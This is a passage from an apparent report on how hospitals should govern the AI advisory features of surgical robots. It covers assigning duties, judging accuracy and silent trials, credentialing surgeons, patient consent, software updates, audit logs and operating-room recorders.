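George says that engineers don't need to become data scientists to do this. But they would need training and enough clinical help to know which errors matter. An engineer can find that a new version labels 3% fewer ducts, but a surgeon has to say whether the ducts it no longer labels are the difficult ones.

Each function needs an owner on the clinical side. Joyce and colleagues recommend pairing someone who knows the clinical work with someone who knows the technology, and want the second to be a hospital employee even if a vendor supplies the tool. Duke Health, where one of them works, names a clinical owner and a model owner for every AI tool. When staff flag a safety report as involving AI, both owners join the hospital's usual review, along with a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team.

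### Who holds which duty

*From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and image-guided brain surgery, argues that hospitals should assign responsibilities across a tool's whole life instead of relying on the clinician. The table assigns them for a robot's advisory function. It combines the roles that George, Hashimoto and colleagues, and Joyce and colleagues describe, but no hospital has tested this exact division of duties.

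| Duty | Who answers for it | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a function and set limits on its use | Chair of the oversight committee | The clinical owner makes the case; engineers and IT staff report on tests |
| Watch its accuracy | Automation safety officer | Surgeons and pathologists supply later findings; the quality department checks the work |
| Review updates | Lead device engineer | The vendor discloses changes; the committee decides on any that could alter the advice |
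| Suspend it for all users | Automation safety officer, or a named deputy out of hours | Anyone in theatre can raise the alarm; only the committee can restore the function |
| Report outside the hospital | Patient safety or risk manager | The safety officer supplies the records |
| Tell patients | Operating surgeon | The committee supplies plain wording and current error rates |

The safety officer has to be able to suspend a function immediately, because a dangerous overlay could be in use in another theatre within the hour. Only the committee can restore the function, so a surgeon who wants it back that afternoon can't pressure the safety officer into restoring it. Any surgeon can still ignore the advice or hide it during an operation.

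Hashimoto and colleagues expect the surgeon to explain to patients what the AI does, what could go wrong and how the surgeon can overrule it. Few surgeons will know a function's error rate in their own hospital unless somebody tells them.

The vendor contributes information but doesn't answer for any of these duties.

### How duties fail

In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. ONC likens this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence, each with a different job. The survey covered only who was accountable, not what each one did, so some of the four may have had the same job.

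Suppose the lead surgeon and the lead engineer share the duty of reviewing updates, and a new version of the overlay arrives with a note about "improved visualisation". The engineer installs it, confirms that it runs and assumes the surgeon will judge the labels. The surgeon sees that engineering has passed the update and assumes somebody has tested it. Each has acted reasonably, but nobody has compared the new labels with the old ones.

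Only 3% of hospitals in the survey said that nobody was accountable. But assigning a duty does not ensure that anyone carries it out. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, a directive already gave the National Center for Patient Safety and the quality office oversight of patient safety programmes. Yet the department's inspector general, VA OIG (2026), reported that officials had deployed two generative AI chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the centre. It found that an "informal collaboration" between two officials drove the work and that there was no formal mechanism for tracking the risks.

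VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility, according to VA OIG. The department classed a different AI tool, which writes clinical notes, as high-impact, which meant it required testing and human oversight. But staff were using the chat tools for clinical work too. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that 79 of the 135 prompts staff had shared on an internal site were clinical. A hospital that describes a surgical robot's overlay as a visual aid and leaves the rest to the surgeon could make the same mistake.

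Duties also lapse when people leave, so Joyce and colleagues recommend reassigning them whenever someone changes jobs. A hospital can test its arrangements by choosing one of the robot's functions and asking several theatre staff who could switch it off tonight. The arrangements aren't working if they give different names or none.

### George's four readiness levels

George's framework grades hospitals on how prepared they are to run surgical robots. It covers governance, finance, workforce, operations, risk and data, and has four levels with signs that an outsider could look for.

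| Level | Signs |
|---|---|
| Reactive | No standing robotics committee or dedicated coordinator; a department head chose the vendor; the hospital accepted data-sharing terms without legal review |
| Operational | The committee meets but refers major decisions upward; incident reports cover mechanical failures but not software; the hospital relies mainly on the vendor's analysis of performance |
| Strategic | The committee controls a budget; legal and engineering staff help negotiate data terms; the hospital assesses effects on staff before expanding and tests its plans for downtime |
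| Adaptive | A standing process reviews proposals for more autonomy; the search for near misses combines clinical, technical and vendor data; the hospital can analyse its data without the vendor's platform |

The signs, such as whether a hospital has a committee with a budget, are useful because they are hard to fake. George also warns that a hospital with uneven progress may do worse than one at the operational level throughout. For example, a hospital might collect excellent data but have nobody with the authority to act on a warning in it.

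The signs have a serious gap, though, when they are used to judge how a hospital oversees advice. George says that a strategic hospital has "defined accountability for algorithm performance", but none of the signs for that level would show whether it does. A hospital could control its budget, negotiate its contracts well and rehearse for downtime without ever measuring how often an overlay is wrong. Anyone using the framework for this purpose should add signs such as a named person who can produce last quarter's error figures and a record of when staff last practised switching a function off.

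George describes the signs as expert judgement and says that nobody has tested the levels against hospitals' results. Other researchers have proposed similar scales. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres in which researchers found three types of governance: well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. The VA's informal arrangement seems to fit the interpersonal type, which suggests that even a very large organisation can depend on a few people who know each other.

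### Why autonomy level is a poor guide to readiness

George argues that a hospital's readiness should rise with the autonomy level of its robots. At levels 0 and 1, hospitals mainly need sound purchasing, basic governance and surgeon training. As robots approach level 2, hospitals also need policies on overseeing algorithms, and at level 3 they should be adaptive in all six areas.

Some of this is justified because a robot that moves by itself can injure a patient before anyone reacts, so the theatre team must know how to stop it and take over. A surgeon who reads a label and decides whether to cut has at least a moment to think.

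But George's own example of tissue wrongly labelled as possibly malignant doesn't fit the scale, because the label can harm the patient even if the robot never moves by itself. George counts robots that only follow the surgeon's hands as level 0 (Lee and colleagues count them as level 1), so a level 0 robot could cause this harm. The framework would let a poorly resourced hospital with such a robot begin with streamlined rules for risk and data, on the grounds that these systems raise simpler questions of accountability, yet George uses the mislabelled tissue to illustrate how complex those questions can be.

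The paper's requirements for a hospital with a level 2 robot also vary. In one example, the hospital needs at least strategic readiness in governance, risk and data. Under a later licensing proposal, it would need adaptive readiness in every area.

A hospital could grade a robot's movement and advice separately and prepare for whichever is more demanding. The grade for advice would depend on how strongly the function directs the surgeon, how badly a wrong output could hurt the patient, and whether the surgeon can check the output another way. A force gauge on a robot that makes no movements of its own would need little beyond calibration and training. A label on a hidden artery would need the full set of duties in the table above.

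### A minimum version for a small hospital

Small hospitals have the least capacity for this work. ONC's figures appear to show that 62% of hospitals belonging to a group monitor all or most of their models, compared with 47% of critical access hospitals (small, remote ones) and 38% of independent hospitals. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, another press release that deserves some caution, reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders. Organisations with one or two sites planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT and quality budgets on AI oversight, and only 15% were highly confident that they could produce a full audit trail within 30 days.

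George suggests that such hospitals start with governance, staffing and operations. If the robot gives advice, they also need some way to record and check it from the beginning. A workable minimum might look like this:

- The existing patient safety committee acts as the oversight committee. A surgeon, an anaesthetist, a theatre nurse and a patient attend when an advisory function is on the agenda, and the hospital buys in legal and engineering help.
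- One surgeon is the clinical owner of each function.
- A safety manager or senior nurse takes on the automation safety officer's duties, with protected hours, a deputy and the power to suspend.
- Every advisory function stays off until the committee approves it, and the hospital keeps a one-page list of those in use.

This arrangement covers the decisions, but not the expertise or the number of cases that oversight requires. Suppose a hospital does 40 robotic gallbladder operations a quarter. The robot gives one piece of advice in each, as an overlay that is wrong 5% of the time, so staff would expect two errors a quarter. If the error rate doubled, they would expect four, but chance alone would produce four or more in about one of every seven quarters at the original rate. Ten such hospitals together would expect 20 errors a quarter, and chance alone would almost never produce 40. The hospitals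 would have to use the same software version and count errors in the same way.

Hospitals could share this work through a regional panel, a larger neighbouring hospital or a specialty society. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that societies use their existing clinical databases to watch for drift across many hospitals. According to Joyce and colleagues, the American College of Radiology already collects results from certain AI tools automatically, reports back to each hospital and looks for wider trends. In Britain, *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* proposes a chief AI officer for the whole specialty of colorectal surgery, who would assess new tools and work with hospitals' digital leads.

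Public money could pay for some of this. The US government once set up regional centres to help hospitals adopt electronic records. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), a researcher named Nong proposes these centres as a model for technical help with AI.

A regional panel can assess a product, test updates and analyse pooled errors, but it can't switch off an overlay in a hospital's operating theatre at short notice or talk to the patient. An American hospital also remains legally responsible for its own injury reports. Before buying a robot, a small hospital should ask whether its staff can turn off each advisory function separately. If nobody on site can take responsibility for turning a function off, it should stay off.

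## Approving an advisory function before surgeons use it

Regulatory clearance allows a hospital to buy an advisory function, but the oversight committee still has to decide whether the hospital's surgeons should use it. To prepare for that decision, staff can first register the function, then read the manufacturer's test results, run the function with its output hidden from the surgical team, and finally release it to a few trained surgeons. When an update changes the advice, they repeat part of the process.

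### What to write in the register

Before approval, the hospital's inventory should list each function's intended use, the patients it excludes, its known failures and the harm it could do if wrong. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, is a useful model for describing intended use. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, covers the medical condition, the patients, the users and the system's place in the patients' care.

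An entry for an imaginary gallbladder overlay might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function and version | Bile duct overlay, version 3.2 |
| Intended use | Outlines the cystic duct and common bile duct during planned gallbladder removal |
| Excluded patients | Severe inflammation, or earlier surgery on the bile ducts |
| Known failures | Outline disappears in smoke and shifts when an instrument covers the duct |
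| Harm if wrong | Surgeon may cut the common bile duct, which can need major repair |
| Independent check | Clear the surrounding tissue and confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder |
| How to turn it off | Foot switch, with no effect on the camera picture |

If the manufacturer can't say which patients it left out of its tests, the committee should limit the function to the kinds of patients the tests included.

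Hashimoto and colleagues advise hospitals to examine what kinds of errors a system makes, as well as how many. Suppose two overlays are each wrong in 2% of operations. One fails to label the cystic duct, which the surgeon should cut, and the other labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct. The wrong label is far more dangerous because surgeons already make that mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97% of which were caused mainly by a visual illusion.

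### Reading the manufacturer's test results

Manufacturers often lead with accuracy, the share of all answers that were right. One bile duct detector that Cosma and colleagues review was 94.4% accurate on 499 short video clips. They worked out from its published results how the answers must have divided:

| | Duct in the clip | No duct in the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports a duct | 465 | 25 | 490 |
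| Software reports no duct | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 468 | 31 | 499 |

Sensitivity is the share of real ducts that the software finds, here 465 of 468, or 99.4%. Specificity is the share of duct-free clips that it correctly leaves unmarked, here only 6 of 31, or 19.4%. The accuracy looks good because nearly every clip contained a duct, so software that reported a duct every time would have scored 93.8%.

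A surgeon in theatre needs the predictive values to judge how far to trust the answer on the screen. The positive predictive value is the share of reported ducts that are real, here 465 of 490, or 94.9%. The negative predictive value is the share of "no duct" answers that are right, here 6 of 9. Both depend on how often a duct is in view. If only half the clips had contained one, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 55%.

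Whether sensitivity or specificity matters more depends on the harm each error causes. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, compare two imaginary melanoma detectors. They prefer one with 96% sensitivity and 30% specificity to one with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because a missed melanoma can kill. Missing a bile duct is also worse than a false alarm. But very low specificity can eventually make a warning useless, because a surgeon who sees false alarms throughout an operation may stop paying attention to real warnings.

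### Why accuracy per image can mislead

Many developers measure accuracy image by image, while a surgeon needs the advice to be right at particular moments in an operation. An overlay that analyses 24 images a second and is right in 99% of them gets 144 of 14,400 images wrong over ten minutes of dissection. The surgeon may see only a flicker if the wrong images are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the overlay is wrong for six seconds, which may be when the surgeon is placing a clip. An overlay this accurate could therefore still give dangerous advice in every operation.

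The committee should ask for the share of operations in which the function was dangerously wrong when the surgeon could have acted on it, and for separate results on each structure. That share is more useful than overall accuracy. In an outside test of software that marks safe and unsafe zones for dissection, overall accuracy was 92%, but sensitivity for the safe zone was only 52%. Cosma and colleagues point out that background pixels, which are easy to classify, can dominate overall accuracy.

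Accuracy can hide weaker performance on rare findings. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) describes software that judges whether the surgeon has exposed the gallbladder's anatomy properly. On one of three criteria, the software's accuracy was 0.91, but its macro-average F1 score, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, was 0.72.

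The committee also needs to know where the test images came from. Neighbouring images from one operation look almost alike, so if developers train the software on some and test it on others, they are partly testing it on near-copies of its training images. One model in the review by Cosma and colleagues scored 0.96 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outlines after a random split of images, but missed much of the anatomy in another set of images. Developers should keep all the images from one patient on the same side of the split, and test the finished software at hospitals that supplied no training data.

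Small test sets can also hide weaknesses. Another system, which judged the same gallbladder view during 40 planned operations, had a reported specificity of 100%. But only six of those operations lacked the proper view, so its true specificity could plausibly be as low as 61%.

Few products are likely to come with strong evidence. Of the 39 studies of gallbladder software that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 had not gone beyond early offline tests or internal validation. Difficult operations were often missing from the data, and no study showed that the software reduced bile duct injuries.

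### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the function runs during real operations but the surgical team can't see its output. Reviewers later compare the output with what was really there. This tests the software on the hospital's own patients, cameras and surgical techniques without exposing anyone to wrong advice. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for these trials, warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool may work in one hospital but not in another.

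The hospital has to ask the manufacturer whether the robot can record advice without displaying it. If it can't, engineers may be able to send a copy of the camera feed to a separate computer, or run the software on recordings after each operation. Recordings will miss some faults in the live system, such as a delay on the screen.

Before the first case, the committee should write down what counts as a dangerous error. For the gallbladder overlay, it might be labeling the common bile duct as the cystic duct in the minute before the surgeon places a clip. Two surgeons then review each video separately, without seeing the software's output, and a third settles disagreements. For software that labels tissue as cancerous, the reference standard would be pathology.

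*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found on site. No formal guidelines existed for running such trials.

Hospitals can also use the results of a silent trial in their safety work. In an English chest X-ray project, staff hid the AI's output from radiologists and used the results to prepare the safety case required under DCB0160, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

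Smoke, heavy bleeding and unusual anatomy may be rare in ordinary cases, so staff should add recordings that contain them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for similar stress tests before live use, such as tests on scans distorted by metal implants. Staff should report results from these difficult cases separately, because they don't show how often the software fails in routine work.

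### How many silent cases are enough

Suppose a function makes no dangerous error in 60 silent operations. If its true error rate were 5% of operations, the chance of this result would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. A clean run is therefore unlikely at any rate above about 5%, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. A shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by *n* when there are no errors in *n* operations.

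The last column below uses the earlier example of a hospital that does 40 robotic gallbladder operations a quarter.

| Silent operations without a dangerous error | True rate could still be about | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 4.5 months |
| 150 | 2% | 11 months |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 2 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 19 years |

The limit holds only if reviewers would have recognised any error that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none. If the hospital's reviewers spot only half of the dangerous errors, the true rate could be as high as about 10% even after 60 apparently clean operations.

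A function could still cause serious harm after 300 clean operations. Cosma and colleagues put the rate of major bile duct injury at 1.5 to 3.6 per 1,000 keyhole gallbladder operations. A function with a 1% dangerous error rate would give ten pieces of dangerous advice per 1,000 operations, assuming one per affected operation. Surgeons would follow about six of them if they behaved as they did in the overlay experiment. If all six caused a major injury, the number of major injuries would more than double. That is a worst case, since surgeons would stop some of these errors before they caused damage and the overlay might prevent other injuries. But a silent trial of this size is much better at exposing a bad function than at proving one safe.

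The committee should also decide beforehand what it will do if it finds one error. One error in 60 operations raises the upper limit on the true error rate to nearly 8%. A rule of no errors in 300 operations would reject many good functions, because a function with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail more than three times out of four.

### If the hospital has too few cases

A hospital that can't reach these numbers could pool its cases with those of other hospitals that use the same software version. Ten hospitals the size of the one in the example would complete 300 operations in about ten weeks. Each hospital should still check its own results, because a good average could hide a problem with one hospital's cameras.

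The hospital could also run the function on archived recordings of three hundred consecutive operations. This would give an estimate without a two-year wait, provided the manufacturer didn't train the software on those recordings. But the archive may not reflect current equipment or practice, and *From scanner to scalpel* argues for distinguishing between evidence from old data, from silent trials and from live use when judging how mature a system is.

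A small local trial is worthwhile even when results from elsewhere are strong. If something about the hospital's equipment makes an overlay fail in 10% of operations, a trial of 30 cases has about a 96% chance of including at least one failure.

If the numbers remain small, the committee can approve the function only for uses where the surgeon can easily check the advice. A ruler or a label on a clearly visible organ might qualify. A label on an artery hidden behind bone should stay off until other hospitals have produced enough evidence.

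### Testing in stages

Surgery has a framework for introducing new techniques and devices gradually, called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study). Guzman and colleagues describe how researchers have adapted it for robots that contain AI:

- **Stage 0:** Developers test the AI separately, then on computers and simulators.
- **Stages 1 and 2a:** Surgeons use it on their first patients, and developers refine it.
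- **Stage 2b:** Several hospitals study it together and agree which patients and measures a trial should include.
- **Stage 3:** Researchers compare it with an appropriate alternative, usually in a randomised trial.
- **Stage 4:** Hospitals monitor it over the long term.

DECIDE-AI applies mainly to the early live stages. It sets out what researchers should report, so following it doesn't mean that a system is safe. IDEAL is most useful to a hospital for finding out what a manufacturer has skipped. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, for example, found that an overlay led surgeons to draw fewer unsafe incision lines. That was a stage 0 study, so it supports further testing but provides little evidence about patients' outcomes.

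Training on more images doesn't move a system to a later stage. *From scanner to scalpel* notes that an algorithm trained on millions of past observations may still have no evidence from live use.

### A first trial in theatre

*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a stage 1 trial at a London hospital. The surgeon used an endoscope, without a robot, to remove tumours of the pituitary gland through the nose. AI software outlined the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland. Later versions also outlined the carotid arteries on either side, which the surgeon must avoid.

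In tests on recordings from 13 patients, the software identified 88.0% of the sella's pixels but only 13.6% of the arteries'. The team had set no formal pass mark before the trial, but considered an overlap score of about 70% for the sella a reasonable minimum.

To protect patients, the team kept the normal picture on the main screen and showed the overlay on a second monitor only after someone pressed a foot pedal. Staff also practised on a simulator, learned the system's limits and checked that it worked before each operation. An observer took notes, and the team logged every change to the software.

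Eight patients took part, but the overlay ran in only six operations because the computer failed to start properly on one day. In the first operation, the software marked part of the carotid area, a danger zone, as sella, a safe one. The labels improved after the team added artery outlines and more training data, but they were still only partly correct in a later patient who had already had two operations. Khan and colleagues found no complications caused by the AI and no significant distraction of the surgeon.

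These results show that the system can run in theatre, but they are weak evidence of safety. With no complications in six operations, the true complication rate could still be as high as 39%. The team used four versions of the software, none of them in more than two operations. One surgeon led all six operations, and the team introduced the overlay as a teaching tool rather than as a guide for decisions.

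A hospital can copy these safeguards for its own limited release, even if the product is already on sale. Two or three trained surgeons might use the function in 20 planned operations while a colleague watches how they respond to its advice, which a silent trial can't test. The committee would review every operation before letting more surgeons use the function or including harder cases.

### Credentialing surgeons to use advice

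Hospitals check a surgeon's qualifications (credentialing) and then authorise particular operations (privileging). *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper on robotic gallbladder surgery by Porter, Jorge and colleagues, warns that these checks often don't assess basic robotic skills or how surgeons choose patients. Manufacturers' courses teach surgeons to operate the machine, but surgeons don't have to complete a set number of supervised operations before working independently, or show that they can identify key landmarks.

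A surgeon who can't identify a duct unaided can't check whether a robot has labelled it correctly. Porter and colleagues cite a review of 50 publicly available videos of robotic gallbladder removal in which only four surgeons had properly exposed the anatomy before cutting. Public videos may not represent ordinary practice, but the result is a reason not to treat experience with a robot as proof that someone can judge its advice.

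A hospital could therefore authorise surgeons separately for each advisory function that might cause serious harm. To qualify, a surgeon would:

- identify the relevant anatomy without the overlay;
- explain which patients the function excludes and how it fails;
- reject wrong overlays mixed into recorded operations;
- turn the function off and continue on a simulator.

Porter and colleagues note that airlines use a similar approach. Experienced pilots who move to a new aircraft practise handling failures in a simulator and fly under supervision before they qualify.

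According to Hashimoto and colleagues, formal certification would also give patients a simple answer about whether their surgeon is qualified to use the system. But a certificate would mean little if surgeons could earn it by passing a quiz after an online course. The hospital should set a minimum score for catching wrong overlays and retest surgeons after an update that introduces new kinds of error.

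### What to tell patients before they consent

Patients may expect a robot with AI to be free of errors, or fear that it will operate by itself. Surgeons should explain what the function does and, as Hashimoto and colleagues recommend, discuss the risks of malfunction and bias, their own training and experience with the system, and how care would differ without it.

How much the surgeon tells the patient should depend on the risk. A force gauge may need only a sentence, but the surgeon should discuss an overlay more fully if it could influence where they cut. The surgeon might say that the software outlines the bile duct, that it can be wrong, and that the operation can go ahead without it. If the patient prefers to go without it, the team should leave the overlay off.

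Surgeons should also avoid making a clean trial sound like a guarantee. *How to do it*, a paper on thyroid surgery, recommends the rule of three for explaining complications that a surgeon has not yet had. After 60 silent cases without a dangerous error, a surgeon could tell the patient that the hospital has found none so far, but the real rate could be as high as 1 in 20 operations.

If the manufacturer wants to train its software on a recording of the operation, that is a separate request. Hashimoto and colleagues distinguish consent to AI in a patient's care from consent to reuse of the patient's data. A patient should be able to accept the overlay but refuse to have their data reused.

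### Approving software updates

A new version can give different advice, so the results of earlier tests may no longer apply. Intuitive delivers new functions to da Vinci 5 robots in American hospitals through Network CCM, its remote update feature. Robots already in use received the Force Gauge this way. Intuitive presents this feature as a way to reduce administrative work and plans further "sequential software releases".

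Remote updates can bring corrections to patients sooner, and they don't require an engineer to visit each robot. But if someone can add a function without entering the theatre, surgeons may find new advice on the screen before the committee has discussed it. Intuitive's announcement doesn't explain how much notice hospitals get, whether they can test an update first, or whether they can return to the earlier version. A hospital should settle four things with any manufacturer before it accepts remote updates:

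- **Notice:** The manufacturer describes each change to the advice in writing, early enough for the hospital to test it.
- **Version records:** The hospital can see which version each robot runs and when it changed.
- **A retest set:** Staff can run the old and new versions on the same recordings from the hospital's own operations.
- **A way back:** The hospital can restore the earlier version, or at least turn off the changed function and keep using the robot.

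The retest set might contain 100 recordings with agreed answers, including difficult cases and past errors. If the new version corrects eight labels but gets two wrong that the old version got right, its overall score improves, but a surgeon must look at the two new errors because one of them could be a mislabelled bile duct. The hospital shouldn't give these recordings to the manufacturer for training, since the software could then do well on them without becoming more accurate for other patients.

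A security patch that leaves every output unchanged needs only the engineer's approval. Any change to the advice should go to the committee for a new approval, even if the regulator agreed to it in advance under a change control plan. A small correction may need only the retest set and a short silent run, while a new label or warning should go through the whole process.

When delaying an update is also dangerous, or the earlier version has a fault, the hospital can install the update but keep the advisory function off until staff have tested it. This is possible only if the robot allows the update to be installed without turning the function on.

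## Recording advice and detecting when its accuracy falls

Tests before approval show how accurate an advisory function was at that time. To learn whether it stays accurate, a hospital has to record the advice surgeons receive, check a sample of it against what was actually in front of the surgeon, and watch for a rise in errors. Manufacturers seldom plan to do this themselves. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

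### What to record about each piece of advice

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of each piece of advice, the surgeon's response and the outcome. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software that reads prostate biopsies, recommends recording the software version, the scanner and staining conditions, the AI's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis, and the reason for accepting or rejecting the suggestion. Surgical audit trails could follow the same model, with the camera image in place of the slide.

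An entry for the imaginary bile duct overlay might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:17 | Automatic |
| Operation | Case 318, planned gallbladder removal, moderate inflammation | Theatre record |
| Function and version | Bile duct overlay 3.2 | Automatic |
| Input quality | In focus, light smoke | Automatic |
| Advice | Outlined one structure as the cystic duct (image saved) | Automatic |
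| Stated confidence | 91% | Automatic |
| Display | Overlay visible at the console | Automatic |
| Surgeon's response | Hid the overlay, cleared more tissue, clipped a different structure | Reviewer, from video |
| Surgeon's reason | Outlined structure looked too wide | Surgeon, after the operation |
| Later finding | Advice wrong: the structure was the common bile duct | Two reviewers, from video |
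| Patient's outcome | No bile leak at 30 days | Clinic record |

This entry describes a near miss, which American rules don't require the hospital to report. Without the entry, the hospital would probably never learn of the error.

The committee also has to decide what counts as one piece of advice. An overlay that redraws itself 24 times a second could fill the log with thousands of entries per operation. The committee might instead count one advice event per clip, using the outline shown on the screen in the minute before the surgeon places that clip. If the definition changes later, the error rate may change even though the software is the same.

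The system should also record when the advice function was running, when it was off and when it couldn't interpret the picture, because a log of advice doesn't show when the software failed to give a warning. Reviewers can then look through whole operations for moments when it should have given one.

### What the system has to capture by itself

A surgeon with both hands on the controls can't fill in a form, and a form completed afterwards depends on memory, so the software should automatically save everything up to the surgeon's response. It should keep the camera picture both with and without the overlay, so that reviewers can judge the anatomy before they see the advice. The clocks on the robot, the video recorder and the patient monitor must also agree. If they differ by 20 seconds, a reviewer may match a label to the wrong clip.

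The surgeon's response is harder to capture. Video shows what the surgeon cut, but a surgeon who didn't follow a label may have rejected it, missed it or already decided what to do. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform for scan-reading software where doctors can rate any output, and a negative rating opens a fixed list of questions about the reason. A surgeon could similarly give feedback quickly by marking the moment with a foot pedal and choosing a reason after the operation.

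To find out whether advice changed a decision, the hospital needs to know what the surgeon intended beforehand. Li and Wang's (2026) review, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. In surgery, the surgeon could record the initial decision by marking the intended cut before switching on the overlay.

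The log should include the system's stated confidence because the hospital can check it against how often the advice is right. If the overlay gives 200 labels with about 90% confidence, about 180 should be right. If reviewers find only 160 right, the confidence shown to surgeons is misleadingly high.

### What operating-room recorders have shown

Some hospitals already record whole operations. The best-known system, the OR Black Box, combines video and sound from the theatre with the patient's vital signs and data from devices. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) found 17 studies of such recorders in clinical use. All 17 used the OR Black Box, and its founder co-authored 13 of them.

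The studies suggest that recorders pick up events that written notes miss. In one study of 131 keyhole operations, recordings let researchers examine both injuries and near misses involving the needle that surgeons insert blind to inflate the abdomen. *The OR black box in urology* cites first-year data with a median of 20 errors per operation, far more than any hospital receives in incident reports. But the count depends on what reviewers call an error. When Siegel and colleagues combined three studies, they estimated about one error every seven minutes, with a confidence interval so wide that it included zero.

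It's less clear that recording makes surgery safer. One hospital reported fewer technical errors and communication failures after a year of use, but staff may have been more careful because they knew about the cameras. The 17 studies covered costs, safety, team behaviour and technical skill, but not the accuracy of software's advice. They show that hospitals can collect this kind of record, but not that hospitals can use it to detect failing software.

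### Who holds the data

If the vendor stores the log, the hospital may be able to see the robot's error rate only through the vendor's analysis. George describes a hypothetical hospital that has the highest rating for electronic records but has never negotiated terms to stop the vendor from pooling its surgical data, and places it at the lowest level of readiness for data governance. A contract should let the hospital export the complete log, in a format its staff can read, during the contract and after it ends. It should also prohibit the vendor from deleting entries without notice.

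Standard data formats would also make auditing easier. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) write in *Unveiling the Algorithm* that missing logs and inconsistent data formats make AI hard to audit across hospitals. Some hospitals avoid part of the problem by processing data in-house, as the PACS-AI platform does with identifiable scans.

Most clinicians seem content for the hospital to own recordings. Twelve of 13 participants in *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording* preferred this arrangement. In *SAGES consensus recommendations on surgical video data use, structure, and exploration*, respondents ranked clinicians and patients above researchers and industry for access.

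Privacy law limits how much a hospital should collect. Hashimoto and colleagues list the principles of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which include collecting only the data that is necessary and keeping it only as long as necessary. They also point out that a patient's right to deletion is hard to honour once a company has trained a model on the data. An audit trail of advice can be much less intrusive than a black box because it needs the endoscope's picture, the overlay and the log, but no microphones or cameras pointed at staff.

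### Fear of surveillance

In *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 699 French theatre staff and 132 patients about black box recorders in operating theatres. About 82% of the staff feared that managers would use recordings for surveillance and control, and 77% that someone would use the data against them. Most staff mistrusted working in a theatre with a recorder, though only 11% had experience of one. Patients were much more supportive, with 85% in favour.

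People with strong feelings were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire, and a narrower log of advice might worry staff less. But a log of overrides still records how often each surgeon disagreed with the software. If surgeons expect managers to count those disagreements, some may follow advice they doubt or leave the advice function off, and either would distort the data.

More than 95% of the staff wanted formal consent and clear rules on who owns the data and what it may be used for. A hospital could give each surgeon a code, let only the safety officer and reviewers match codes to names, and rule out using the log to rank surgeons. Cosma and colleagues similarly advise against using automated video scores alone to decide who may operate. The hospital can't promise surgeons anonymity, because an investigation of a serious injury may require identifying them.

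### Whether the records can end up in court

Teodor Grantcharov, the surgeon who invented the OR Black Box, argues that recordings are safe from plaintiffs' lawyers. He says in Relias Media's *Newly developed surgical ‘black box’ is similar to airplane device* that the US Health Care Quality Improvement Act protects data collected for peer review, and that lawyers can't obtain recordings that a hospital has already destroyed or anonymised. But he accepts that a hospital must hand over video if the law requires it, according to University of Toronto Magazine.

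A hospital shouldn't rely on the first argument, because the Act mainly shields people who take part in peer review from claims for damages. State laws and a separate 2005 federal law protect the documents, but generally not a patient's original records. Early deletion isn't safe either, since a hospital that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the evidence, and deletion would also destroy the data it needs to monitor the software.

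*Ethical perspectives on surgical video recording for patients, surgeons and society* notes that European rules may also let hospitals leave data collected for quality improvement out of the patient's record. Once a video is part of that record, people can often obtain it.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to store facts and opinions separately. The hospital would keep the automatic log with the patient's record for as long as a claim is possible, and reviewers' comments in its protected quality files. Its lawyers would have to confirm that local law allows this. The log could help a surgeon as easily as harm one. The entry above, for example, would show that the surgeon recognised a dangerous label and rejected it.

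### Judging whether advice was right

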